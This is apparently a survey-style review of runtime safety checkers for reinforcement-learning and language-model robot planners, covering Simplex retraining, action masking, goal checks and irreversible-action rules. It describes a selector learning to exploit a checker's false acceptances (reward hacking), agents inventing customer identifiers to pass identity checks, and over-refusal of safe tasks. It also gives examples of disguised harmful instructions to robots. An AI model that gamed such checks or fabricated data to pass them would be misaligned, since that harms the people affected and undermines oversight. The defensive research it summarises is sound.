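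On the drone task, three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96% without a checker and zero with one. The version of PPO that chose from a short list of actions had no violations even without a checker, and its reward of −0.11 equalled its best result with one.

These results, like the comparison of methods, may not carry over to a selector that chooses between corridors. The 2026 experiments described above don't show which recording rule would suit such a selector, because they compare training with and without a checker.

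### Retraining after a takeover

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the baseline controller stays in charge once it takes over, so a single mistake by the advanced controller can end the mission. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining a learned advanced controller while the baseline controller is in charge, then returning control to it.

Suppose the hospital robot's checker rejects a command and the robot brakes for two seconds. If the network normally gives ten commands a second, it can propose 20 more during that time. The robot carries out none of them. For each one, a simulator predicts the robot's next state and the program calculates a reward:

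- If the command would take the robot to a state that the baseline controller might not be able to keep safe, the reward is a large negative number.
- Otherwise, the reward depends on how well the command serves the task.

The program stores these examples and updates the network with them. Phan and colleagues found that retraining was steadier when it also reused the original training examples, and more effective when they added random noise to the recorded proposals.

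The system then needs a rule for handing control back to the retrained network. One option is to simulate the network for a set number of steps and return control only if no takeover would occur. A simpler option is to wait until the system is well away from the states in which the network would trigger a takeover. Both rules keep control from passing rapidly back and forth because they are stricter than checking only that the next command is safe. The decision module still checks every command after the handover, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on whether the retraining worked.

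Phan and colleagues used a simulated pendulum and two learning algorithms to choose between two training methods. The first method replaced each unsafe action with the baseline controller's action, recorded the replacement and continued the episode. The second recorded the unsafe action with a penalty, then ended the episode safely. They trained each network for a million time steps and tested it from 1,000 random starting positions. Networks trained on the replacements proposed an unsafe action in every test run, while those trained with the penalty never proposed one.

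The result fits the example in which the straight corridor keeps its score of 6. But the methods also differed in whether the episode continued after an unsafe action, so the recording rule may not explain the whole difference. The comparison used only one training run for each method and algorithm.

For retraining a later version of the architecture, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) makes the opposite choice. It prefers to record the baseline controller's actions, because this requires neither a simulation nor a model of the system. Retraining there starts from a network that has already learned the task and reuses the network's earlier examples, so recording the baseline controller's actions may be less harmful than it was in the pendulum test.

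### Learning to cross a junction with masked actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) used masking to teach a car to turn at a junction without signs. The network chooses between waiting and setting off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Before each choice, the checker predicts the paths of the car and all the traffic until the turn is complete. It assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and surrounds each with a region of uncertainty, which starts at 2 m and grows over time. If the car's region would overlap another vehicle's, the checker masks that acceleration. If it masks all three, the car waits.

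The mask leaves the network free to learn how to cross considerately. Isele and colleagues trained one network to avoid making other drivers brake, with a reward of 1 for crossing and a deduction of 0.1 for each time step on which another vehicle braked. They trained another to keep its distance, with a reward for crossing of 0.1(d − 10), where d was the smallest distance in metres to any other vehicle. A gap of 4 m earned −0.6 and a gap of 50 m earned 4. Each network trained on 20,000 simulated trials. The researchers report that the two networks learned different behaviour and that neither had a collision.

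They also give a probabilistic guarantee. If each of m vehicles has a safety margin of κ standard deviations, the probability that any of them leaves its margin is at most

m / 2κ².

In their example, κ is about 7.6, which gives a bound of roughly 0.9% for one vehicle and 4.3% for five. Even with one other vehicle per trial, this would allow about 170 such departures in 20,000 trials, so the guarantee is much weaker than the reported result. The guarantee also assumes that prediction errors are equally likely in both directions and that other drivers try to avoid a collision. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover adversarial drivers.

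Masking removes the credit problem, but the network never trains on the consequences of masked actions. Its scores for setting off into heavy traffic are therefore extrapolated from other situations. These scores do no harm while the mask is in place, but training does nothing to make them reliable if it is removed.

### Training both levels to prefer safe subgoals

Instead of refusing unsafe subgoals, ITES, the method in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trains both the selector and the executor to prefer behaviour that learned models predict to be safe. The selector learns to minimise

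L = −Q + aD − bP + λC,

where Q is the expected task reward, D is a penalty for subgoals too far away to reach in the allotted steps, and P is the cost model's estimate of the probability that the subgoal is safe. C is the expected number of unsafe steps in the rest of the episode, with later steps counting for less. The weights a and b are fixed, while λ rises when C exceeds a set limit and falls towards zero when it doesn't. The term with C is there because the cost model alone led the selector to choose safe points behind obstacles, which the executor could not easily reach.

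For the executor, the program uses a world model to simulate pursuing a subgoal for a random number of steps. It then uses the cost model to estimate how safe the resulting state is and adds this estimate to the executor's training objective. Checking every imagined state instead made training less stable, partly because the world model's errors build up over time.

The ITES experiments simulated a four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm pushing an object. A step counted as unsafe if the robot was too close to a wall or the object was in a forbidden area. The table compares ITES with the most successful method that had no separate selector.

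| Task | Steps per episode | ITES success | Best single-level success | ITES unsafe steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 500 | 88% | 38% | 15.2 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 500 | 35% | 5% | 183 | 200 |
| Pushing | 100 | 42% | 5% | 12.8 | 25 |

The hierarchy probably explains much of the gain in success. In the C-shaped maze, two other hierarchical methods, one of which ignored safety, succeeded about as often as ITES. The safety terms in ITES reduced its cost to 42% below that of the hierarchical method with a simpler safety term. Training only the selector for safety reduced unsafe steps substantially. Adding the executor's safety term reduced them further and made the results more consistent, because a robot can break a rule on its way to a safe subgoal.

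The formula for L shows why this is a preference and not a guarantee. If b is 10, a subgoal with a 60% estimated chance of being safe scores 3.9 worse than one with a 99% chance. The selector will prefer the riskier subgoal if its expected reward is more than 3.9 higher and the other terms are equal. A checker that required 99% would refuse that subgoal, whatever the reward. The safety requirement is also lenient, since a robot in the W-shaped maze can spend 200 of its 500 steps too close to a wall and still count as safe.

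The limit also applies to the average number of unsafe steps, so individual results can exceed it. In the C-shaped maze, the paper reports 15.2 ± 17.3 unsafe steps. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, some results must have exceeded the limit of 25, because numbers between 0 and 25 that average 15.2 cannot vary that much. Training also begins with 30,000 random steps, which would be hazardous on a physical robot.

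### Does the selector come to rely on the checker?

*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent may grow dependent on its checker and perform poorly without it. This happened to some networks in the pendulum test by Phan and colleagues, which trained them all with protection from unsafe actions. Once the protection was removed, the networks that had learned from the replacement actions failed every test run, while those that had learned from penalties passed every one. Training with a checker therefore doesn't have to make a selector dependent on it.

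The drone benchmark supports this less directly. With projection, the checker changed 46% of the actions of one version of PPO when the program recorded A, but only 2% when the program added a penalty. The intervention rate measures how often a selector needs correction, but not how badly it would do without the checker. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the checker in place when they evaluated the trained policies.

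Penalties don't help if the selector has no better option. *Learning When to Act* fixed the time between commands in its pendulum task, so the controller could no longer adjust it. The checker then intervened on 80.6% of steps, even though the controller had trained with it.

Designers may reasonably let the selector rely on the checker to some extent if the checker is always present. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same checker in training and deployment so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary interventions. But reliance makes an imperfect checker riskier, because the selector proposes more unsafe goals and a larger share of the accepted goals is therefore unsafe. With the error rates from the earlier example, cutting the unsafe share of proposals from 46% to 2% lowers the unsafe share of accepted goals from about 1.9% to about 0.05%. A selector that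 has learned to avoid unsafe goals therefore adds protection, even though the proof of safety does not account for it.

### Can the selector learn the checker's mistakes?

Reward can also push a selector towards unsafe goals that the checker fails to catch. Suppose the hospital robot could take any of 100 shortcuts between beds and drip stands, all of them unsafe. The checker refuses 98 and wrongly accepts two. If an untrained selector picks shortcuts at random, the checker accepts 2% of its proposals. If the selector loses 10 points for each refusal and gains 6 for the time saved by each accepted shortcut, it will learn to propose only the two that pass, and the same checker will then accept every unsafe shortcut it proposes.

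The selector learns to favor a harmful shortcut only if the reward does not reflect the harm. If the robot loses 100 points when it snags a tube during training, the selector has a reason to avoid that shortcut. But if it snags a tube only once in 1,000 passes, the average loss is 0.1 points per pass, and the shortcut still looks worthwhile. The errors most likely to remain after training therefore cause harm that is rare or that the reward leaves out, such as blocking a fire door.

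The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues cannot reveal this problem because it assumes a sound checker. They warn, however, that a penalty for refusals could fail through *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Isele and colleagues reported collision-free training, which is mildly reassuring because their checker relied on an imperfect forecast that the network could in principle have exploited. But their margins were wide, and the simulated drivers did not try to cause collisions.

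Learned checkers have more errors that a selector can learn to exploit. The policy in *Turning Safety into Competence* trains against a checker based on a learned critic, and both levels of ITES train against a learned cost model. ITES keeps updating its cost model with new experience, which should correct errors that lead to recorded violations. However, the model's accuracy was measured on 30,000 steps of random movement. A trained selector doesn't choose subgoals at random, so the model could score well on that test and still be wrong about the subgoals the selector prefers.

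None of these experiments compared a checker's false-acceptance rate on the same selector's proposals before and after training. A simulator that records the true outcome of every accepted proposal would allow this comparison. If the rate rose during training while the checker stayed the same, the selector would have learned to make unsafe proposals that the checker accepts. Designers who rely on a measured error rate should measure it on the trained selector's proposals. In a system like Neural Simplex, which keeps retraining its network during operation, they would have to repeat the measurement as the network changes.

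## Does the division of labour hold when the selector is a language model?

Suppose the hospital robot has an arm and takes instructions in words. Someone tells it to take the blood samples to the laboratory and, on the way, to unplug the machine beside bed 4 so that the cleaners can use the socket. A language model, acting as the goal selector, turns the request into a list of steps. The machine is a ventilator, but a checker that considers only positions, speeds and distances would accept the plan because the floor is clear and the arm can reach the plug without touching anyone.

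The robot's earlier proposals consisted of a position and a speed, and the checker could calculate whether they were safe. With a language model as the selector, the danger depends on what the machine does and who needs it. The proposals are also much harder to list. Liu and colleagues' robot chose among 81 points, so it could mask the bad ones. A simulated household robot in one recent test has only nine skills, such as grabbing an object or putting it on another. With 30 objects, these skills give 1,950 possible steps and about 10³³ ten-step plans. Most of these plans are impossible or pointless, but no checker could go through them all in advance.

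A checker that uses formal logic needs the goal and the safety rules translated into symbols, and the translation can be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of this problem. On one benchmark, 96.1% of automatic translations into a standard planning language had valid syntax, but only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In most of these cases, even a flawless checker would check the wrong problem.

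### Checking the goal before making a plan

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, check what an instruction is meant to achieve before they let a planner work on it. Their system, RuleGraph, uses a language model in several separate roles:

1. Write the rules. The model turns six general principles, such as harming nobody and keeping exits clear, into rules about the objects in the building. One such rule forbids touching a person while holding a knife. The model does this without seeing the instruction.
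2. Judge the parts. The system splits the instruction into parts and judges each in the context of the whole. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and removes as few as possible to break the combination.
3. Set a safe goal. The system writes a goal from the parts that remain and checks the situation that the goal would bring about. If it finds no safe goal, the robot refuses before any planning starts.
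4. Plan. The planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies all the relevant rules.
5. Revise the goal. If the planner cannot satisfy the rules, the goal goes back for revision. Planning restarts only if the new goal is feasible, passes the safety check and differs from the old one. Otherwise the system commits to no plan.

With the hospital robot, the second step should reject unplugging the ventilator and keep the delivery of the samples to the laboratory.

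The planner starts by writing a separate plan for each rule. A simulator first rejects plans that are physically impossible, such as grabbing an object with full hands. A judge, which is also a language model, then decides whether the plan obeys its rule, and the planner gets up to seven rounds to correct it. The system then combines the plans in pairs, checks each combined plan against both sets of rules, and continues until one plan satisfies every rule.

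The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the system shows the judge only what the robot would do, because language models can write convincing explanations for bad plans. Withholding the explanation doesn't remove the risk from repeated tries.

The later checks also depend on the judge's decisions, because once the judge has assessed the parts, the system drops any rule that would make an approved part impossible. If the judge wrongly approved unplugging the ventilator, the system might drop the rule that forbids it, and the later checks could not apply that rule.

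### What the goal check achieved

Taheri and colleagues used two sets of instructions. The first contains 70 attacks that the robot should refuse completely. The researchers wrote the 97 instructions in the second set themselves, and most of these mix harmless requests with one harmful request. The table shows how often the final plan caused the harm and how often the system did exactly the right thing. RoboGuard and SafePlan are earlier safety systems for robots that use language models.

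| System | Attacks: harmful plan | Attacks: correct | Mixed: harmful plan | Mixed: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan, one judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

The older systems did well on pure attacks because the right response was to refuse everything. On the second set, they usually accepted or refused each instruction as a whole. RuleGraph also completed all 40 entirely safe instructions, so its zeros did not come from refusing everything.

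Most of the improvement probably came from working out a safe goal, though planning rule by rule also helped. When the researchers kept the goal check but replaced the separate plans with one plan checked against all the rules at once, two of the 97 mixed instructions led to harmful plans and correct handling fell to 67.0%. The system with one plan and one judge, which did not check the goal first, produced 14 harmful plans and handled only 18.6% of the instructions correctly.

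Taheri and colleagues also let an attacking program see each system's internal decisions and rewrite its instructions in response. The rate of harmful plans rose to 10% for RoboGuard and 8.6% for SafePlan but stayed at zero for RuleGraph. RuleGraph also produced no harmful plans on the 70 attacks when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o in every role.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Zero failures in 97 instructions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The same model acts as planner and judge, so it may misunderstand the same object in both roles. The system also received a symbolic description of each scene, so it did not have to recognise objects such as a ventilator from a camera image.

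RuleGraph may also be slow, though the paper gives no planning times. With eight relevant rules, it could need 15 planning stages (eight, then four, two and one). If each stage takes seven rounds, and each round uses one language model call to plan and one to judge, RuleGraph could make up to 210 calls before any revision of the goal.

### Which actions can the robot undo?

A checker can offer a stronger guarantee if it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated rover that maintains an unoccupied base near the Moon's south pole. A language model proposes the steps, and the checker treats an action differently depending on whether the rover could undo it.

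In one mission, a power unit has switched itself off because a module inside it has failed. The spare listed in the inventory is broken too. The only working modules are in units that are still running, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

The checker keeps a record of what the rover knows, in which each fact is true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial information and sensor measurements can settle a fact. The inventory can't, and neither can anything the language model asserts. After each action, the sensors confirm the expected effect, refute it or leave it undecided. The checker then applies this rule, which Huang and colleagues call asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, or AKR:

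| What the rover knows about a precondition | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| It is undecided | Try once | Wait until sensors settle it |
| It is false | Refuse | Refuse |

A *precondition* is something that must be true for an action to work as intended. The hospital robot can assume it knows which cupboard holds the floor polisher, because looking in the wrong one loses only a minute. Before unplugging a machine, it would have to verify that no patient depends on that machine.

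When an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the checker looks for the cheapest way to settle them. Let U be the set of undecided preconditions and t the current time. The cost is

c*(U, t) = min Σ c(σᵢ),

where c(σᵢ) is the time taken by observation σᵢ, and the minimum runs over sequences of observations that settle everything in U and start before their deadlines. If no such sequence exists, the cost is infinite.

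Permission from Earth counts as a precondition that only a request to Earth can settle, so the system needs no separate mechanism for asking a person. The request takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send it by 616.5 seconds. Suppose that at 612 seconds the rover needs both permission and a serial number, which takes 5.7 seconds to read. If it read the number first, it could not send the request until 617.7 seconds, which is too late, so the checker sends the request first.

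### Three theorems and a certified hold

Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about this design. The first is that no irreversible action ever starts on a false precondition, whatever the language model proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It requires that:

- the trusted initial information is true;
- actions change only what the model of the base says they change, and observations change nothing;
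- other changes affect only equipment that reports its state before every action, and none occurs between the report and the action;
- sensor readings and conclusive judgements about effects are correct.

In the proof, the rover's record of facts is true at the start and every update keeps it true, so any precondition the record lists as true is true. By the same argument, an action that needs permission never starts before the rover has received it.

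The second theorem gives the minimum time that this safety requires a policy to spend settling the undecided facts. It covers every policy that decides using only the time and the recorded facts, and that carries out an irreversible action only when all the action's preconditions are known to be true. AKR spends exactly this minimum, unless another action would have settled one of the facts faster than a sensor. If the minimum is infinite, no such policy can perform the action for the rest of the mission.

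This leads to the *certified hold*, in which the rover stops and identifies an irreversible action that no such policy could still carry out. The rover enters this hold when Earth refuses permission, when it is too late to ask, or when no sequence of observations can determine whether the preconditions are met. The certificate requires that sensors without a deadline can observe everything except Earth's permission and the facts that equipment reports automatically.

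The third theorem says that every mission ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. In addition to the conditions above, it requires that:

- each action has some chance of succeeding fully, and some chance of giving conclusive evidence, whenever its preconditions are true;
- a valid plan of limited length exists at every point before the mission ends, and the rover can get to every sensor reading that is still available without doing anything irreversible;
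- the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists.

The theorem also shows that, if no action fails, there are at most 1,523 rounds of planning and acting for the repair missions and 1,572 for deliveries. But nobody can prove that a language model will always find a valid plan, so the system also limits the rover to 80 actions and 200 calls to the model. The first theorem still holds with these limits, but a mission can now stop without reaching either of the two guaranteed endings.

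A certified hold is more informative than the hospital robot's ordinary stop, which could mean either that no safe goal existed or that the search was too short. However, the hold covers only the blocked action, so another route to the goal may remain. The algorithm stops as soon as Earth refuses a request, even if the language model's request was unnecessary.

A slow planner can also cause a certified hold. In two of three runs of the repair mission with an early deadline, the language model requested permission in time and the rover completed the repair. In the third run, the model made the request at 723.5 seconds, 107 seconds too late. The hold was justified by then, but a faster decision would have avoided it.

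### How the lunar rover performed

In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, AKR never carried out an irreversible action on a false precondition. These trials used a conventional search program instead of the language model. The researchers made up to 100% of the inventory wrong and interfered with up to 100% of the plans that contained an irreversible action.

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two older rules, from the planners FF-Replan and K-replanner. FF-Replan's rule allows every action unless a precondition is known to be false, and it led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials. K-replanner's rule requires verified preconditions even for reversible actions, and it led to no hazardous actions. AKR's safety therefore comes entirely from its treatment of irreversible actions.

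The researchers replayed all 2,033 trials in which the FF-Replan rule had led to a hazardous action, including some with incorrect observations. The main danger was proceeding when information was missing. In 1,405 trials, nothing had checked the false precondition, and in another 616 a check had been inconclusive. False inventory entries caused only the remaining 12.

The researchers then tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a detailed physical simulation of the rover. In 58 runs under AKR, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The checker withheld all 23. The FF-Replan rule allowed all 21 such proposals in its 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of these eight, the rover tried to deliver cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover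 could not pick it up.

The extra caution usually added little time. In 17 of the 19 cases where AKR withheld a delivery, one 5.7-second reading settled the question. On the missions where all three rules were tested, the typical AKR run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under the K-replanner rule. The K-replanner rule could also leave the rover stuck. The rover had to empty its gripper to read a serial number, but the rule did not let it put the object down until it had verified that the shelf was free. AKR allowed the rover to try because putting an object on a shelf is reversible.

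AKR completed 20 of 21 runs involving unexpected faults or obstacles, while procedures written in advance completed none of the same missions. After engineers revised the procedures for six of the seven missions, one of the two procedural systems completed four of the six and the other completed all six. The procedures were faster at routine deliveries, taking about 470 seconds compared with AKR's 1,201. These times exclude the language model's computing time, because the simulation stopped its clock during each call. In a typical AKR run, planning calls added 744 seconds.

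Of AKR's 58 runs, 48 succeeded and four ended in a certified hold. In another run, the rover finished the task but could not obtain the evidence to confirm it. In the remaining five, it dropped an object where it could not retrieve it. The checker had treated picking up and putting down as reversible because the rover can reverse them when they succeed. The hospital robot can likewise reverse carrying a blood sample, but it cannot reverse dropping one. Designers would therefore have to classify actions by how they can fail as well as by what they are meant to do.

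### When the sensors are wrong

The first theorem no longer applies if a sensor reading is false. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by reversing a share of the readings at random. AKR caused no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. At 5%, two of 1,000 trials contained a hazardous action, and at 10%, four did. The effect is small because a wrong reading is dangerous only when it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action.

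In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong, which is well within the range where no hazardous actions occurred. But the error rate was 4.7% for readings of whether the gripper held something, though there were only 64 of these. The random trials also treated errors as independent, whereas near the lunar pole one long shadow could spoil many camera readings at once. Huang and colleagues list this among the conditions they still have to test.

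### Giving the planner a reason

When AKR withholds an action, it identifies the missing facts for the planner. A refusal alone would not show what to change. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference an explanation makes when a language model plans household tasks.

Their checker uses formal rules about objects and hazards. A language model drafted some of the rules from safety documents, and a human expert accepted, corrected or rejected each one. The checker approves safe plans and prompts the user for help when it lacks information. If a plan is unsafe, it gives the chain of reasoning, for example that the microwave is on and the pot inside is metal, which may cause sparks. The language model then revises its plan or stops.

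| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals achieved | Safe tasks refused | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 15.2 s |
| Checker without reasons | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% | 40.5 s |
| Checker with reasons | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% | 25.5 s |

Both versions of the checker prevented hazardous actions, but the language model refused a third of the safe tasks when the checker gave no reasons for its rejections. Most of these refusals do not seem to be false rejections by the checker, because giving reasons reduced them while the checker's rules stayed the same. The language model refused 16.5% of safe tasks without a checker, and adding the checker with reasons raised this by only about four percentage points.

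The zero hazard rates depend on the rules and the planner. With only the rules drafted from documents, 11.0% of plans contained a hazardous action, hardly better than with no checker. With the full set of rules but a weaker language model, the figure was 1.3%. Changing the planner would not affect this figure if the checker were sound. Wu and colleagues also gave the checker a scene description that people had verified. Their vision system was 76.3% accurate and took 168 seconds per scene, far longer than planning took.

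### Intervening before the plan is finished

A checker can also give its reasons while the language model is still working. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before giving a plan. These models sometimes find a valid plan and then lose it. In one of five planning problems, moving passengers by lift, 84.4% of the largest model's failures came after it had reached a valid plan.

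SafeInferCom pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. It makes a temporary copy of the model's state and asks the copy to write down the plan implied by the reasoning so far. A formal checker then examines this plan:

- If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and uses the plan.
- If the plan breaks no rule but does not yet reach the goal, the model continues.
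- If the plan breaks a rule, the system adds the reason to the model's text, and the model continues from there.
- If the same kind of mistake occurs at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

The researchers examined 128 cases by hand, and the extracted plan matched the model's reasoning in 87.5% of them. A mismatch could make the system correct a mistake the model had not made. But it cannot make the system accept an invalid plan, because the checker approves the same extracted plan that the system returns.

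The next table gives the results for the largest model. The last column shows the time within which 95% of tasks finished.

| When the checker gives feedback | Valid plans | Average time | 95% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.8% | 132 s | 276 s |
| After a complete attempt | 92.6% | 151 s | 329 s |
| During generation | 93.2% | 130 s | 357 s |
| During and after | 98.4% | 116 s | 288 s |

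Intervening early saves time on average because the system can stop as soon as a valid plan appears. Difficult tasks take longer because each correction adds text and checks. Using both kinds of feedback gave the most valid plans and the shortest average time. In a simulated household, a medium-sized model improved from 20% to 69% with both, but produced more than six times as much text.

Xu and colleagues do not report how often their system wrongly refuses a safe task. A conventional planner solved all 500 of their main test problems, so every failure was on a solvable problem. The system failed on 6.8% of them with feedback during generation and 1.6% with both kinds of feedback. These figures are not comparable with the 20.2% in Wu and colleagues' study. Most "unsafe" plans in the main tests broke the rules of a puzzle, for instance by moving a block with another on top of it, and caused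 no harm. The checker was exact for those puzzles, but household hazards are much harder to define.

Neither method is fast enough for a robot that has two seconds to find a goal. The hospital robot would have to finish this kind of check before setting off, or stand still while it waited.

### Where the 94% and 5% figures come from

Feedback helps only if the language model can use it. Dantas and colleagues' survey highlights *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings. The study tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, which look up orders and change bookings by calling software tools. Before an important change, the agents must verify the customer's identity, summarise the change and get consent.

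Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated conversations with two fairly small language models. In the version with the most safety checks, the same model planned, acted and checked each action against the company's rules. The researchers measured the safe success rate,

SSR = (number of tasks completed with no violation) / (number of tasks).

A single violation anywhere in a conversation excluded it, even if the final booking was correct. After a blocked action, the agent completed its task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the more complex shop tasks. The checking also multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

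The 94% figure is a maximum across settings, and the original paper describes it in two ways. The abstract refers to 94% of rule-breaking actions, while the introduction refers to intercepting such actions in up to 94% of conversations. These measures differ because a checker could intercept one action in a conversation and miss another.

More importantly, the study did not test a checker with a real veto. The agent had three attempts at each turn, and if the checker rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues did this to keep the conversation going and counted any resulting violation as unsafe. A real veto would have prevented these violations, but it would not by itself have raised safe success, because a blocked agent still has to find a permitted way to finish.

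According to the original paper, violations in otherwise successful tasks came mainly from agents that invented customer identifiers to pass the identity check. The survey describes a different failure, in which the checker also blocks the invented identifiers and the agent loops without finishing. That account is doubtful for this experiment because the rule of accepting the third attempt should end such a loop.

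Dantas and colleagues rate the finding as very low certainty because nobody has replicated it independently. They cite two other benchmarks that show a similar gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely, though results from one also showed that an agent designed for safety could narrow it. Stronger models might recover from refusals more often than the two in the original study. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the distinction between a safe action and a safely completed task is sound.

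### Why refusing actions can leave the goal unexamined

An action-by-action checker tests whether the next step breaks a rule, but it may never assess what the steps will achieve together. In one of Taheri and colleagues' examples, the instruction was for a robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its socket and put it on a closet shelf. Walking, grabbing and putting something on a shelf are all ordinary actions, but together they disabled a safety device. RoboGuard had translated its safety principles into a rule against switching the detector off, which did not cover moving it. It also added a requirement that the detector end up on the shelf, so the attacker's goal became one of the safety rules. RuleGraph assessed the intended result, found no safe part to keep and refused.

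Refusing a step also leaves the agent with the same goal. If the hospital robot's checker forbids it to unplug the ventilator, the language model may propose switching off the socket and, if the checker refuses that too, moving the plug to a dead socket. Each proposal needs its own rule, and the search continues until the checker misses one or the system runs out of tries. Explaining the refusal could make this worse if the checker tells the model only that the robot must not pull out the plug. If unplugging the ventilator is removed from the goal, the planner has no reason to look for alternatives.

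AKR has the same gap, despite its theorem. It verifies that an irreversible action will work as described, but not whether the mission is a good idea. If the mission required removing a module that another system urgently needed, the rover would remove it as long as all the listed preconditions were true. Requiring permission from Earth provides some protection, but only for actions the designers have marked as needing it.

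A goal check and a check on irreversible actions could therefore complement each other, although none of these studies combined them. If a language model wrongly included unplugging a machine in the hospital robot's goal, the second check could still block the action until a sensor confirmed that no patient was using the machine. This would work only if the designers had listed that condition in advance and classed unplugging as irreversible, even though the robot can plug the machine back in.
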